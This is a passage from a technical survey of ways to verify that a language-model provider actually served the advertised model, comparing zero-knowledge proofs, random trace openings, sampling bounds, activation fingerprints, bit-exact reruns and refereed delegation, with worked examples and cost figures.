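Two systems brought these methods to language models. zkLLM (Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, 2024) handled models of up to 13 billion parameters. zkGPT (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) handled the much smaller GPT-2, which could run on an ordinary server processor. According to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), neither went as far as a client would need, because zkGPT is a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM focuses on particular components of inference. DeepProve covers every token of an answer, but only for small models.

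| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | — | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | — | — | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million; Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU servers | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | — | 1 to 3.7 s | Yes |
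| NanoZK (2026) | One transformer block of width 128 | One CPU | 94 s | About 6 kB | About 1.8 s | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (17 billion active) | One H100 GPU | About 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request | 17 to 21 s | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | No |

The rows can't be read as a ranking because the systems differ in hardware, security level and input length, as Xia and colleagues caution about their own comparison. Wang measured complete blocks only up to width 128, whereas GPT-2's blocks have width 768, so the 14-minute estimate for the smallest GPT-2 is a projection. NanoZK's proofs are small, about 83 kB for twelve layers, because it uses elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash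 functions instead and have much larger proofs.

Anthropic developed FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Because Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, FlashProve has to prove only the part in use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes the provider about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

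Nearly all the tokens in FlashProve's headline speed of 110 tokens a second are context. Solberg explains that, by default, each proof checks only one token, the model's first choice after a window of 1,024 tokens. Batching also raises the speed a great deal. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 17 tokens a second for a single request. This agrees with *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method, which gives 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove one new token. Another setting checks every token of a stored reply, but it accepts some tokens that were not the model's first choice. It also does not check random sampling, and it accepts a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one.

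Its security proofs have had more scrutiny than most. The developers proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the everyday C++ verifier on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The prover's code is not formally verified. That matters less to the client, since soundness depends on the verifier, but a faulty prover could still leak the provider's secrets.

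Each Sable proof reveals a random part of the encoded weights, and after about 19,000 proofs a client could reconstruct the whole model. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models with public weights, and only for auditors and clients who can handle proofs of 106 to 477 MiB. The intended remedy is a second proof, which would show that the verifier would accept the first. This second proof would be much smaller and could hide the weights. Solberg has built some of the parts needed for this but not the complete system.

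Proving has become much faster since 2024, partly because of faster hardware. zkLLM took about 30 picoseconds per parameter per token, while FlashProve takes 0.56 (counting only active parameters) and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5. A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it covers, and about 90 times as long as inference in a fast 8-bit engine.

Much of this overhead comes from the size of the trace. For 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5, the prover has to commit to about 600 billion numbers, which take up several terabytes. Sable stores only the values that pass between layers and recomputes the rest as needed. Xia and colleagues add that AI chips get their speed from low-precision matrix arithmetic, but proofs need exact arithmetic on field elements, and until very recently provers did not use the chips' fastest circuits for it.

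### When the server uses different arithmetic

Song considers the computing overhead of full proofs a smaller problem than the mismatch in arithmetic. Most of these systems prove an integer or fixed-point version of the model, but production servers use floating-point numbers. An honest provider's answer may therefore differ from the proved version's, leaving the provider unable to produce a proof.

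Floating-point results depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers, and this order changes with the software and with the number of requests the processor handles together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, notes that commercial services do not give the same output every time even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. Converting the model to integers adds further differences. On two sets of text, FlashProve's integer model chose a different token from the 16-bit original at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions. If these disagreements were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token answers from the original would match the integer model at every position. Disagreements probably cluster at uncertain points, so full matches should be more common than that, but many honestly produced answers would still fail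 a strict proof. FlashProve's looser setting presumably helps, though it proves less.

When a proof is missing, the client then cannot tell whether the cause is a rounding difference or a substituted model. Song also identifies a problem for the provider. Whether a proof exists depends on hidden values inside the model, so a client that makes enough requests can learn something from the pattern of refusals, even if every proof it receives is zero-knowledge.

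Sable answers the objection by having the server run the integer model. Solberg defines a version of each network with no floating-point steps, in which the inputs determine every rounding, table lookup and sampling decision. The serving software and the prover compute the same function bit for bit, so rounding differences cannot cause a refusal. On Qwen2.5, the integer server generates text slightly faster than an 8-bit floating-point engine for one user, but at 79 per cent of its speed for 32 users. It takes 2.7 times as long as that engine to read the prompts of 32 users.

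The client gets lower-quality output. The integer version of Qwen2.5 has 8.3 per cent higher perplexity than the 16-bit original and picks a different top token at 13.7 per cent of positions. Its score falls from 83.2 to 81.8 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 88.6 to 88.0 per cent on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Two conventional 8-bit versions lose at most 0.2 points on MMLU and 0.4 on GSM8K. Solberg traced about a third of the loss in perplexity to the 8-bit numbers used in attention, and estimates that widening them would increase proving time by 30 per cent for 4,096 tokens and 68 per cent for 16,384.

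The integer model could also fail to return an answer, because some steps have no defined result when a number grows too large. Solberg tested Qwen2.5 on 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 sequences designed to be difficult, and none caused this failure. Somebody who knows the weights might still find an input that does. If the weights are public, the client can at least check a reported failure by running the integer model.

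Bit-exact serving suits a provider willing to adopt it and report its accuracy. It does not help a client of an existing floating-point service. For that case, Song's FlashProve-Next checks sampled pieces of the original computation within a rounding tolerance.

### Proofs for the 1,000 responses

Suppose the provider in the example serves an integer version of model A and commits to its weights before the month begins. It can then prove the 950 genuine responses. It can prove one of the other 50 only if model B happened to return the same text that A would have. That proof would be valid because it concerns what A computes from the prompt, not what the provider ran at the time. The client would still have A's answer, and the provider would have saved no computation, since it must run A to construct the proof.

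If each prompt and response together came to 4,096 tokens, proving all 1,000 responses with Sable would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost around $64. The proofs would fill about 132 GiB, and checking them would take the client five hours on one processor core. An auditor could manage this for a month's sample, but few clients would want it for every conversation.

The provider would therefore have a reasonable excuse for proving only the 100 responses it chose, and the 50 false claims would go unexamined. A client who holds all 1,000 responses can demand the missing proofs and treat each refusal as a failure, but this is fair only if an honest provider can almost always supply a proof. An auditor who never saw the responses has to trust the provider's count of them.

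## The case for committing first and opening random parts

A provider can avoid nearly all the work of a full proof if the client accepts a small, known chance of missing a fraud. The provider has to hash the whole execution trace to commit to it, but then opens only the few values that the client's random challenge selects.

The argument for this trade is that a client rarely needs certainty about a single answer. A provider that swaps models to save money does so repeatedly and faces the check each time. If each check has a one in ten chance of catching a substitution, the chance that 50 substitutions all escape is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. Anchuri and colleagues add that an auditor can send extra test queries and that a client could pay only for answers that pass. Even a modest chance of detection may deter a provider that could also lose its contract.

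### A random path from output to input

The protocol of Anchuri and colleagues starts from a public commitment to the model's weights, which it assumes somebody computed correctly after training. The network's wiring is also public. Each query then takes five steps:

1. The provider runs the model and sends the answer with a commitment to the trace, which here means the activation (output value) of every neuron.
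2. The client replies with a random challenge.
3. The challenge determines a path through the network. It starts at a random neuron in the output layer, moves to a random one of that neuron's parents (the neurons that feed into it), and continues back to the input.
4. For each neuron on the path, the provider opens its activation, the activations of all its parents and the weights that connect them.
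5. The client recomputes each neuron on the path from its parents and compares the result with the opened value. It accepts only if they all match.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. The inputs are 1 and 2. The hidden neurons compute 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 and 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and the first output neuron computes 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. If the path runs through the first output and the second hidden neuron, the client recomputes the 4 and the 11 and accepts.

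Anchuri and colleagues rejected a simpler test, checking one neuron anywhere in the network, because related models often behave almost identically in their early layers. A related model substituted for the correct one would therefore pass many such checks. A path always includes the late layers, where models differ most, and it ends at an input the client already knows.

### Telling two real models apart

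The security argument depends on trace separation. Two models have this property if, whenever their answers to a query differ by more than a set amount, their traces also differ by at least a set distance, except with small probability ε_sep. If the path test misses a trace at that distance with probability at most ε_tst, the client accepts the wrong model's answer with probability at most ε_sep + ε_tst. No theorem guarantees trace separation for neural networks, so Anchuri and colleagues measured it.

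Their first experiment used two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, one for telling dogs from cats and the other for telling dogs from squirrels. Both processed the same 3,522 pictures of dogs. The researchers passed each copy's activations through the first copy's weights and measured the gap between the results. The average gap along a path was at least 0.070 on all 176,100 random paths, although the earliest layers hardly differed.

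The second experiment compared the base Llama-2-7B with its chat version, a harder case because fine-tuning had changed the weight matrices by only about 5 per cent on average. Across 25 text sequences, the mean gap grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

Both experiments support trace separation but are only indirect evidence about the path test. The gaps are differences between the substitute's activations and the genuine ones, which a client never sees. The client can only check whether the opened values agree with each other under the committed weights. Anchuri and colleagues also leave quantized models to future work, and a quantized copy is one of the substitutions a client has most reason to fear.

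### Invented traces

Other-model soundness covers only a provider that commits to the substitute model's real trace. Anchuri and colleagues also define a version between this and full soundness, in which the answer still comes from a real substitute model but the provider may invent the trace.

The small network shows why invented traces are harder to detect. Suppose the provider claims that the second hidden neuron is 5 instead of 4 and computes both outputs correctly from there. The first output becomes 13 and the second is also wrong, but only one sum in the trace is false, and a random path reaches it half the time. In a layer of N neurons, a single path finds one false neuron with probability 1/N. Llama-2-7B has layers of 4,096 neurons or more, so one path could have as little as a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the false neuron. At that rate, the client would need about 2,800 independent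 paths for a 50% chance of finding it. With only one path, the penalty would have to be at least 4,095 times the provider's gain from the lie to deter it.

Anchuri and colleagues tried several automatic methods of forging traces, and all failed by their measure. On Llama-2-7B, about 3.5 million paths through forged traces never came closer than 0.373 to the genuine activations. In another test, they swapped the most and least probable tokens and adjusted the trace to fit, which left a gap of at least 0.031. However, distance from the genuine trace does not guarantee detection. In the small network, half of all paths pass even though the forged outputs are far from the true ones. The researchers claim only that their particular attacks failed.

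Tolerance for rounding makes the problem worse, because a client that allowed too large a difference would accept forgeries. In a test on a tiny network that classifies irises, no forgery matched the genuine activations in all three layers to within 0.001 on average, but every forgery came within 0.308.

The guarantee is weaker, but the provider does very little extra work. On a desktop graphics card, committing to a Llama-2-7B trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds on the same machine to prove an inference by the same model. The opened path is about 3.4 MB, larger than zkLLM's 183 kB proof, and takes 12 milliseconds to check. The provider must also keep the trace until the challenge arrives, because a second run may round differently and produce different values. The trace in this test covered 64 tokens and would occupy about 100 MB at two bytes per value.

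The protocol also needs a client present to send the challenge. Anchuri and colleagues have no secure version that generates the challenge with a hash instead, because a cheating provider with a noticeable chance of passing a check could keep retrying until it passed.

### How many samples the client needs

Suppose a fraction σ of the work behind a response is bad, and the client checks k pieces of it, each drawn independently at random. One draw misses the bad work with probability 1 − σ, so all k draws miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. The client therefore detects the fraud with probability

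1 − (1 − σ)^k.

If half the work is bad, ten samples detect it 99.9 per cent of the time. If a tenth is bad, ten samples detect it 65 per cent of the time, and the client needs 44 to reach 99 per cent. These rates don't depend on the size of the model, so sampling saves the most on large models. But sampling gives little protection when the bad fraction is tiny, as it is when one neuron in a layer is false.

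Song builds FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, around this calculation. It draws pieces in proportion to their computing cost, so a provider gains nothing by hiding the fraud in a few expensive steps. It also uses the Fiat–Shamir method, so the provider can grind. With Q attempts, the chance that at least one draw misses all the bad work is at most Q(1 − σ)^k. To keep this below ε, the number of samples must satisfy

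k ≥ ln(Q/ε) / −ln(1 − σ).

Song allows a total failure probability of 2^-40 over 2^64 attempts, half of which (2^-41) goes to sampling. When σ is 0.5, each sample halves the chance of escape, so the number of samples is k = 64 + 41 = 105. If the provider had only one attempt, 41 samples would give the same risk of detection.

FlashProve-Next takes 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in all. One pool covers reading the context and another covers generating the answer. If these shared a pool, a provider could generate the whole answer with a cheaper model and stay far below the threshold when the prompt was long, because generating 500 tokens after a 10,000-token prompt takes only about 5 per cent of the computation. The third pool is used to check whether the advertised model would have chosen each token. Without it, a provider could write the answer with a cheaper model and then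 run the advertised model over the finished text.

| Bad fraction σ | Samples per pool, one attempt | Samples per pool, 2^64 attempts | Total for three pools | Proving cost relative to σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 128 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 270 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

A provider could instead grind the hashed challenges in later steps of the proof, so Song bounds the chance of escape at every step, not just the sampling step. FlashProve-Next can also take its sampling seed from an outside source. In that mode, Song allows for 2^30 attempts and a failure probability of 2^-20, which requires 51 samples per pool, or 153 in all.

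### What the default threshold tolerates

FlashProve-Next's default threshold is σ = 0.5. Song states that the guarantee allows a provider to skip just under half the work in a pool, or substitute just under half the tokens, in every response.

A single random draw would still catch most of this, since one bad sample invalidates the proof. If a tenth of the work is bad, a draw of 105 samples misses it only about once in 64,000 draws. But a provider that retries in private can easily make more draws than that. Lowering σ to 0.1 removes this opportunity but takes 6.6 times as much computation to prove.

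Song defends the default by arguing that the usual ways of saving money make most of the computation wrong. Routing a request to another model makes nearly every step wrong. Mixing two models token by token would require the provider to keep both loaded, and would save less than half the cost. Tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, mostly support this. Replacing it with another small model made 82 per cent of the work wrong, measured by cost. Quantizing its weights to eight or four bits made every quantized matrix product wrong, and these products made up 68 per cent of the work by the same measure.

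Song found that a provider could almost escape detection by skipping alternate layers in a way that saved 38 per cent of the computation but made only 0.01 per cent of the work count as bad. FlashProve-Next now counts a piece of work as bad if anything it depends on, up to three levels back, is bad. This raised the share counted as bad to 98.7 per cent for the skipped layers and to at least 97 per cent for every other cheat tested.

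Two gaps remain, and Song places both outside the guarantee. One is an unusual shortcut that could save an estimated 70 per cent of the work of processing a long context while only about 4 per cent counts as bad. Nobody has measured how much it would damage the answers. The other arises because attention gives most earlier tokens very little weight, so ignoring the least important ones can change the result by less than ordinary rounding does. For a context of 32,768 tokens, this could save up to 37 per cent of the computation, even with an extra check Song added to limit it. That figure is an upper bound because it assumes the provider knows in advance which tokens it can ignore.

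### Checking native floating point

FlashProve-Next avoids the mismatch between integer proofs and floating-point servers by checking the floating-point computation directly. As the model runs, software hooks record the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step. The prover commits to these records once the response is complete. For each sampled step, it recomputes the output from the recorded input and proves that the recorded output is within an allowed error of the result. Each check starts from recorded values, so rounding errors do not build up from layer to layer.

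Song calculates the allowed error from the size of the terms a neuron adds, using a published "rounding contract" that limits the error of each operation. A fixed percentage of the result would not work, because equal sums can have very different rounding errors. Rounding to bf16, a common 16-bit format, can change a number by about 0.4 per cent. If a neuron adds terms close to 1,000 and −999, the rounding errors could reach about 8, although the true sum is 1. If it adds two terms close to 0.5, the sum is again 1, but the errors cannot exceed about 0.004.

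If the servers keep to the contract, an honest provider can always produce a proof, so it never leaks its secrets by refusing to produce one. In tests on two small models, all 392,928 honest steps fell within the allowance.

However, a common configuration broke the contract in the tests. By default, PyTorch may add up parts of long matrix products in bf16. With this setting, three quarters of the rows that Song checked in two kinds of matrix product exceeded the allowance, by up to 31 times. A provider would have to change the setting and adopt FlashProve-Next's rule for choosing tokens at random, which slowed generation by 4 to 7 per cent in one test. "Native" serving therefore requires some changes to the server, though far fewer than switching to an integer model.

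The check needs to be this detailed. An 8-bit copy of the same weights produced visible errors in 68 per cent of the work when Song checked individual matrix products, but in 3.3 per cent when Song compared only the values at layer boundaries.

FlashProve-Next gives up much of the speed that sampling promises, because it also hides the weights, the hidden prompt and the positions of the samples. Song measured the following costs for Qwen3-0.6B on a consumer graphics card:

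- Committing to the weights took 94 seconds, and a one-time proof that the commitment was well formed took about an hour.
- A proof with all 315 samples, for a sequence of only 152 tokens, took 65 minutes. It was 150 MB long and took 12 seconds to check.
- A newer version with 153 samples took 7.5 minutes on a larger card and produced an 8 MiB proof, which took 11 seconds to check. Song has not yet proved that this version is zero-knowledge.

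Sable is far faster, even on a model about 50 times larger, though it ran on a faster card and does not hide the weights. Song's approach can check more, since it covers closed models and floating-point servers.

### Auditors with predictable habits

A verifier that can check only some of a model's layers might prefer to concentrate on those that affect the output most. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) ranks layers by a statistic of their weights that tends to show how strongly a change in each layer affects the output. The provider commits to the activations of every block, and the verifier then concentrates its checks on the layers with the highest scores.

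If the provider knows the ranking, it can compute the top-ranked layers honestly and cheat on the others. Baser and colleagues therefore add randomness after the provider has published its commitment. With probability γ the verifier audits the top-ranked layers, and otherwise it audits a random selection that fits the budget. As long as γ is below 1 and every layer can appear in some random selection, any layer might be audited. If the provider learned the random selection before committing, it could cheat on the layers left out, just as it could with a fixed selection.

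Baser and colleagues tested provers that knew the verifier's audit policy. When the verifier always audited the top-ranked layers, every deviation escaped, but only 3.98 per cent both escaped and changed the output. When it always chose layers at random, 19.82 per cent escaped, and 10.62 per cent both escaped and changed the output. With an even mixture of the two policies, the figures were 35.12 per cent and 5.38 per cent respectively. A client concerned only with the text might therefore favour auditing the top-ranked layers, but one who wants to know that model A ran needs a high proportion of random audits.

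Their bound extends the sampling formula. If the verifier selects a layer with probability p, and a fraction ρ of the values in that layer are wrong, then k checks there detect the fraud with probability at least

p[1 − (1 − ρ)^k].

Extra checks within the selected layers raise only the part in brackets, so this guarantee never exceeds p. If the budget gives each layer a one in four chance of selection, a provider that corrupts a single layer may escape detection three times out of four, however thoroughly the verifier checks the selected layers.

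The scheme adds 98.6 milliseconds to a 10.2-second inference by the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and verification takes 12 milliseconds. In the researchers' tests, it detected 99 per cent of attempts to skip layers and 90 per cent of attempts to substitute 4-bit weights. But the verifier needs the model's weights, so the scheme suits public models or auditors with privileged access. It also relies on a one-time setup that uses secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could open a commitment to false values.

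### Cut-and-choose

Random audits can check values without revealing them. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) considers a market in which a model's owner wants to know how useful someone's data would be before buying it. Each side runs part of the model on a batch of examples and must convince the other that it did so correctly.

The prover commits to the weights, the inputs and the activations of every layer. The verifier then chooses some examples and layers, and for each choice the prover gives a zero-knowledge proof that the layer's output follows from its input. Cryptographers call this cut-and-choose, because one party prepares all the pieces and the other decides which to inspect.

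Suppose the batch has 100 examples, the model has ten layers, and a dishonest prover corrupts one layer's output in each of ten examples. The verifier audits six layers in each of 25 examples, which is 150 of the 1,000 layer computations, or 15 per cent. On average, the sample includes 2.5 of the corrupted examples, and the verifier finds the fault in each with probability 0.6. Overall, the verifier catches the prover more than 80 per cent of the time.

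If the prover corrupted only one example, the chance of detection would fall to 15 per cent. Wong and colleagues accept this because the final score averages over the whole batch, so one altered example hardly affects it. Their reasoning is weaker for a chatbot, where a single false answer may matter on its own.

The proofs are also much slower than plain openings. In the largest test, auditing 30 per cent of the last section of a model with 1.7 million parameters took 13 minutes. Wong and colleagues suggest charging the verifier for each proof, since otherwise it has an incentive to ask for more.

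### Random openings for the 1,000 responses

Suppose the provider in the example commits to model A's weights before the month begins, and to a trace for each of the 1,000 responses as it serves them. If the model and responses were the size of those in Anchuri and colleagues' test, all 1,000 commitments would take about six seconds of computing with their protocol. The provider could hardly cite computing time as a reason to commit to only 100.

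Whether the client catches the 50 false claims depends on how the provider lies. If it commits to model B's real traces, checking a random path through each of the 50 would probably expose most of them, judging by the Llama experiment. If it invents traces that are consistent almost everywhere with model A's weights, each path might have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of exposing the lie. Checking one path in every response would then give the client about a 1.2 per cent chance of catching any of the 50. The protocol therefore works well against a provider that makes little effort to hide a model switch, but poorly against one determined to forge convincing traces.

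FlashProve-Next would almost certainly expose all 50, unless the provider went back and ran model A. But 1,000 proofs with 315 samples each would take about 45 days on the card that Song used, even for a very small model and short responses. The 153-sample version would take about five days on the larger card. The provider would again have an excuse to prove only 100 responses, and if it picked them from the 950 genuine ones, every proof would pass.

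## The case for running the computation again

A verifier with its own copy of the model does not need a proof. It can run the same prompt through the same weights and check whether the model would have produced the provider's answer. This approach needs little or no change to the provider's servers, and it checks the floating-point model the client paid for, not an integer version of it.

Rerunning also takes less computing time than the original run, because a verifier that already has the answer can process the whole text in a single pass, called prefill. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of generation.

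Rerunning the computation seldom reproduces every number exactly, even when the provider is honest. Either the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept, or the provider has to make its computation repeatable.

### Fingerprints of the last layer

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the provider send a compact record of the model's internal values along with the answer:

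1. After every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the activations of the last hidden layer (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B) and picks out the 128 largest in magnitude.
2. It fits a polynomial, in modular arithmetic, that gives the correct value at each of those 128 positions, and sends the coefficients.
3. The verifier runs the model over the prompt and answer in one pass and finds its own 128 largest activations.
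4. It evaluates the polynomial at those positions and compares the results with its own values.

The polynomial saves the provider from listing the positions. At a position outside the provider's 128, it gives an arbitrary value that will almost certainly not match. Each record takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kB for the full activations of 32 tokens. The method uses the largest activations because rounding disturbs them least. Small activations often result from two large numbers nearly cancelling, so a tiny error can change them completely.

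A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. For 16-bit models, the verifier accepts a record if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas are close where the exponents agree. Honest runs on different graphics processors (GPUs) and software produced at most 28 mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and switching models produced at least 125. The test therefore had no false positives or false negatives, but Ong and colleagues set the thresholds after analysing some of the same results. They also warn that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference is small, and that minor prompt changes or light fine-tuning would be harder to detect.

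A matching fingerprint shows that the advertised model processed the text, but another model may have written it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect a provider that writes with a cheaper model and uses the advertised one only for prefill. Karvonen and colleagues reply that the provider would still have to run the advertised model, which removes most of the reason to cheat. But Karvonen and colleagues' own figures show that prefill costs several times less than generation, so the provider would still save some money. A last-layer fingerprint can also miss tampering in earlier layers. Baser and colleagues tested their layer-by-layer audits against changes designed to leave the final layer's largest activations unchanged.

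### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

To check that the advertised model generated the text, the verifier has to check how the provider chose each token. Many servers score every candidate token, add a random number to each score and pick the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so the verifier can regenerate them if the client and provider agree on the seed. Then only numerical differences in the scores can change the choice.

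Suppose two tokens have scores of 5.0 and 4.8, and the seed adds 0.1 and 0.4. The totals are 5.1 and 5.2, so the verifier expects the second token. If the provider returned the first, the gap between the totals is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it returned a token with a total of 2.0, the gap would be 3.2, which rounding could hardly explain. Token-DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, averages these gaps over many tokens, with a cap on extreme values, and compares the average with those from honest runs.

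The verifier needs the weights, the prompt, the answer, the seed and the exact sampling procedure. The provider stores nothing extra, because the verifier checks the answer itself. In tests on three open models, more than 98 per cent of honestly generated tokens matched the verifier's recomputation. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the 16-bit original almost perfectly, with false alarms held to 1 per cent. Detecting 8-bit storage of the attention cache, which holds intermediate values for earlier tokens, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Small changes take this many tokens to detect because more than 95 per cent of the tokens often still match.

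Karvonen and colleagues also built a fingerprint called Activation-DiFR, which compresses each activation vector with a random projection. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. But it also cannot verify who wrote the text, so they recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

A verifier that knows the sampling seed is much harder to fool. Without the seed, it can only check whether the text's average probability is about right, and a provider can adjust that average. In a simulation of such a provider, detection without the seed fell nearly to chance, while Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still worked. Generation at temperature 0 uses no random numbers, so clients can test open models today without agreeing on a seed. But a provider might treat those requests better than others, so an auditor also needs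 to check ordinary traffic.

A client of a closed model cannot run the computation again, because it lacks the weights. The method in *One Token Is Enough* instead compares a service's answers with those of a deployment the client trusts, such as the vendor's own API. It can therefore detect a reseller that serves a different model, but not a vendor that has changed its own model.

### Why honest reruns differ

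Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A GPU adds the parts of a long sum in parallel, in an order that varies with the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests it handles at once). The order can slightly change the result. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that, in models that turn text into vectors, changing the batch size altered coordinates of order one by about one part in ten million in 32-bit results and about one in ten thousand in 16-bit results on a GPU. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results.

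A small rounding difference can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. Verifiers therefore feed the provider's text through the model instead of generating a new answer to compare with it.

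### What a tolerance lets through

A verifier usually sets its tolerance by collecting runs it knows to be honest, measuring how much they differ, and putting the threshold just beyond that range. The threshold therefore depends on which runs it counts as honest. For one Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues found that two common inference libraries differed about as much as a normal cache differs from an 8-bit one, so a verifier that accepts both libraries would have trouble rejecting the 8-bit cache. The researchers left one library out of their main baseline, and say that users must decide which differences they are willing to accept.

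Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested this on a small workflow in which a language model answers factual questions. The provider commits to its answer. A challenger then reruns the question k times, measures the distance in meaning between the committed answer and each new one, and accepts the committed answer if the median distance is at most 0.608. On questions not used to set the threshold, it accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

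The challenger missed most of the confident wrong answers to the right question, catching 3 of 29 with one rerun and 2 with five. The median distance of these wrong answers was 0.240, well below the threshold. One that reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles was only 0.115 away from a correct answer. More reruns give a more accurate estimate of the distance, but if that distance is below the threshold, they make the challenger more likely to accept the wrong answer.

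Honest answers were typically 0.088 apart, so the threshold was about seven times looser than most questions required. Alimoğlu then set a separate threshold for each question, equal to the average distance between the reruns plus one standard deviation. With five reruns, this caught 19 of the 29 fabrications and accepted all 15 honest answers. The best single threshold that also accepted all 15 caught only 9. But with three reruns, the new rule rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers, because three reruns give a poor estimate of the normal spread.

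These are small samples from a single workflow, and comparing meanings is much cruder than comparing activations. Larger samples can only help so much in numerical checks, too. More tokens help Token-DiFR detect a substitution that moves the average gap outside the honest range, but no number of tokens will reveal one that keeps the average within that range.

### Making inference repeatable

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this tolerance is unnecessary. Inference looks random because verifiers don't know the conditions under which it ran. In tests with two standard libraries, repeated runs matched bit for bit when five things stayed the same:

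- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, at the precision used
- the way the provider splits the model across GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step.

The first four rarely change during service, so the provider mainly has to log one extra whole number per step. The exception was some software for integer-quantized weights, in which parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. For some formats, repeating the computation requires more information even when the batch size is fixed. *Signed but Steerable* describes one type of 8-bit arithmetic in which a result can change by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. A verifier would need those inputs to repeat the calculation, and on a commercial service they may be other clients' prompts.

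The verifier does not need the same hardware as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs. For an attention block of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The provider can then store a hash of a single late activation, instead of a fingerprint that has to be compared within a tolerance, because almost any earlier difference would change that activation. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, although several such models also gave repeatable results on GPUs.

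Emulation is slow, but an auditor needs to check only a sample of records. If 0.1 per cent of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do the arithmetic for these checks in a day for a model with 100 billion active parameters, but that emulation would require at least ten times as many processors. The work is aimed at agreements between states, where even small unexplained differences could matter.

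A provider can also change its software so that batch size has no effect on the output. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab's version reduced throughput by about 20 per cent, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the version in its V4 models. If other services can also keep the overhead minimal, speed will be a weak reason to refuse exact checks.

### Two providers and a weak referee

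A client that cannot rerun the model can use refereed delegation, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed. The client hires two providers for the same job and accepts their answer if they agree. If they disagree, a referee recomputes one small step to determine which answer is wrong.

Suppose the job has 1,024 steps and both providers have committed to a hash of their state after each one. The referee compares the hashes after step 512. If they match, the first difference comes later, and if they don't, it comes at step 512 or before. Each comparison halves the range, so ten comparisons find the first step where the providers started from the same state and reached different ones. At least one of them must have computed that step incorrectly.

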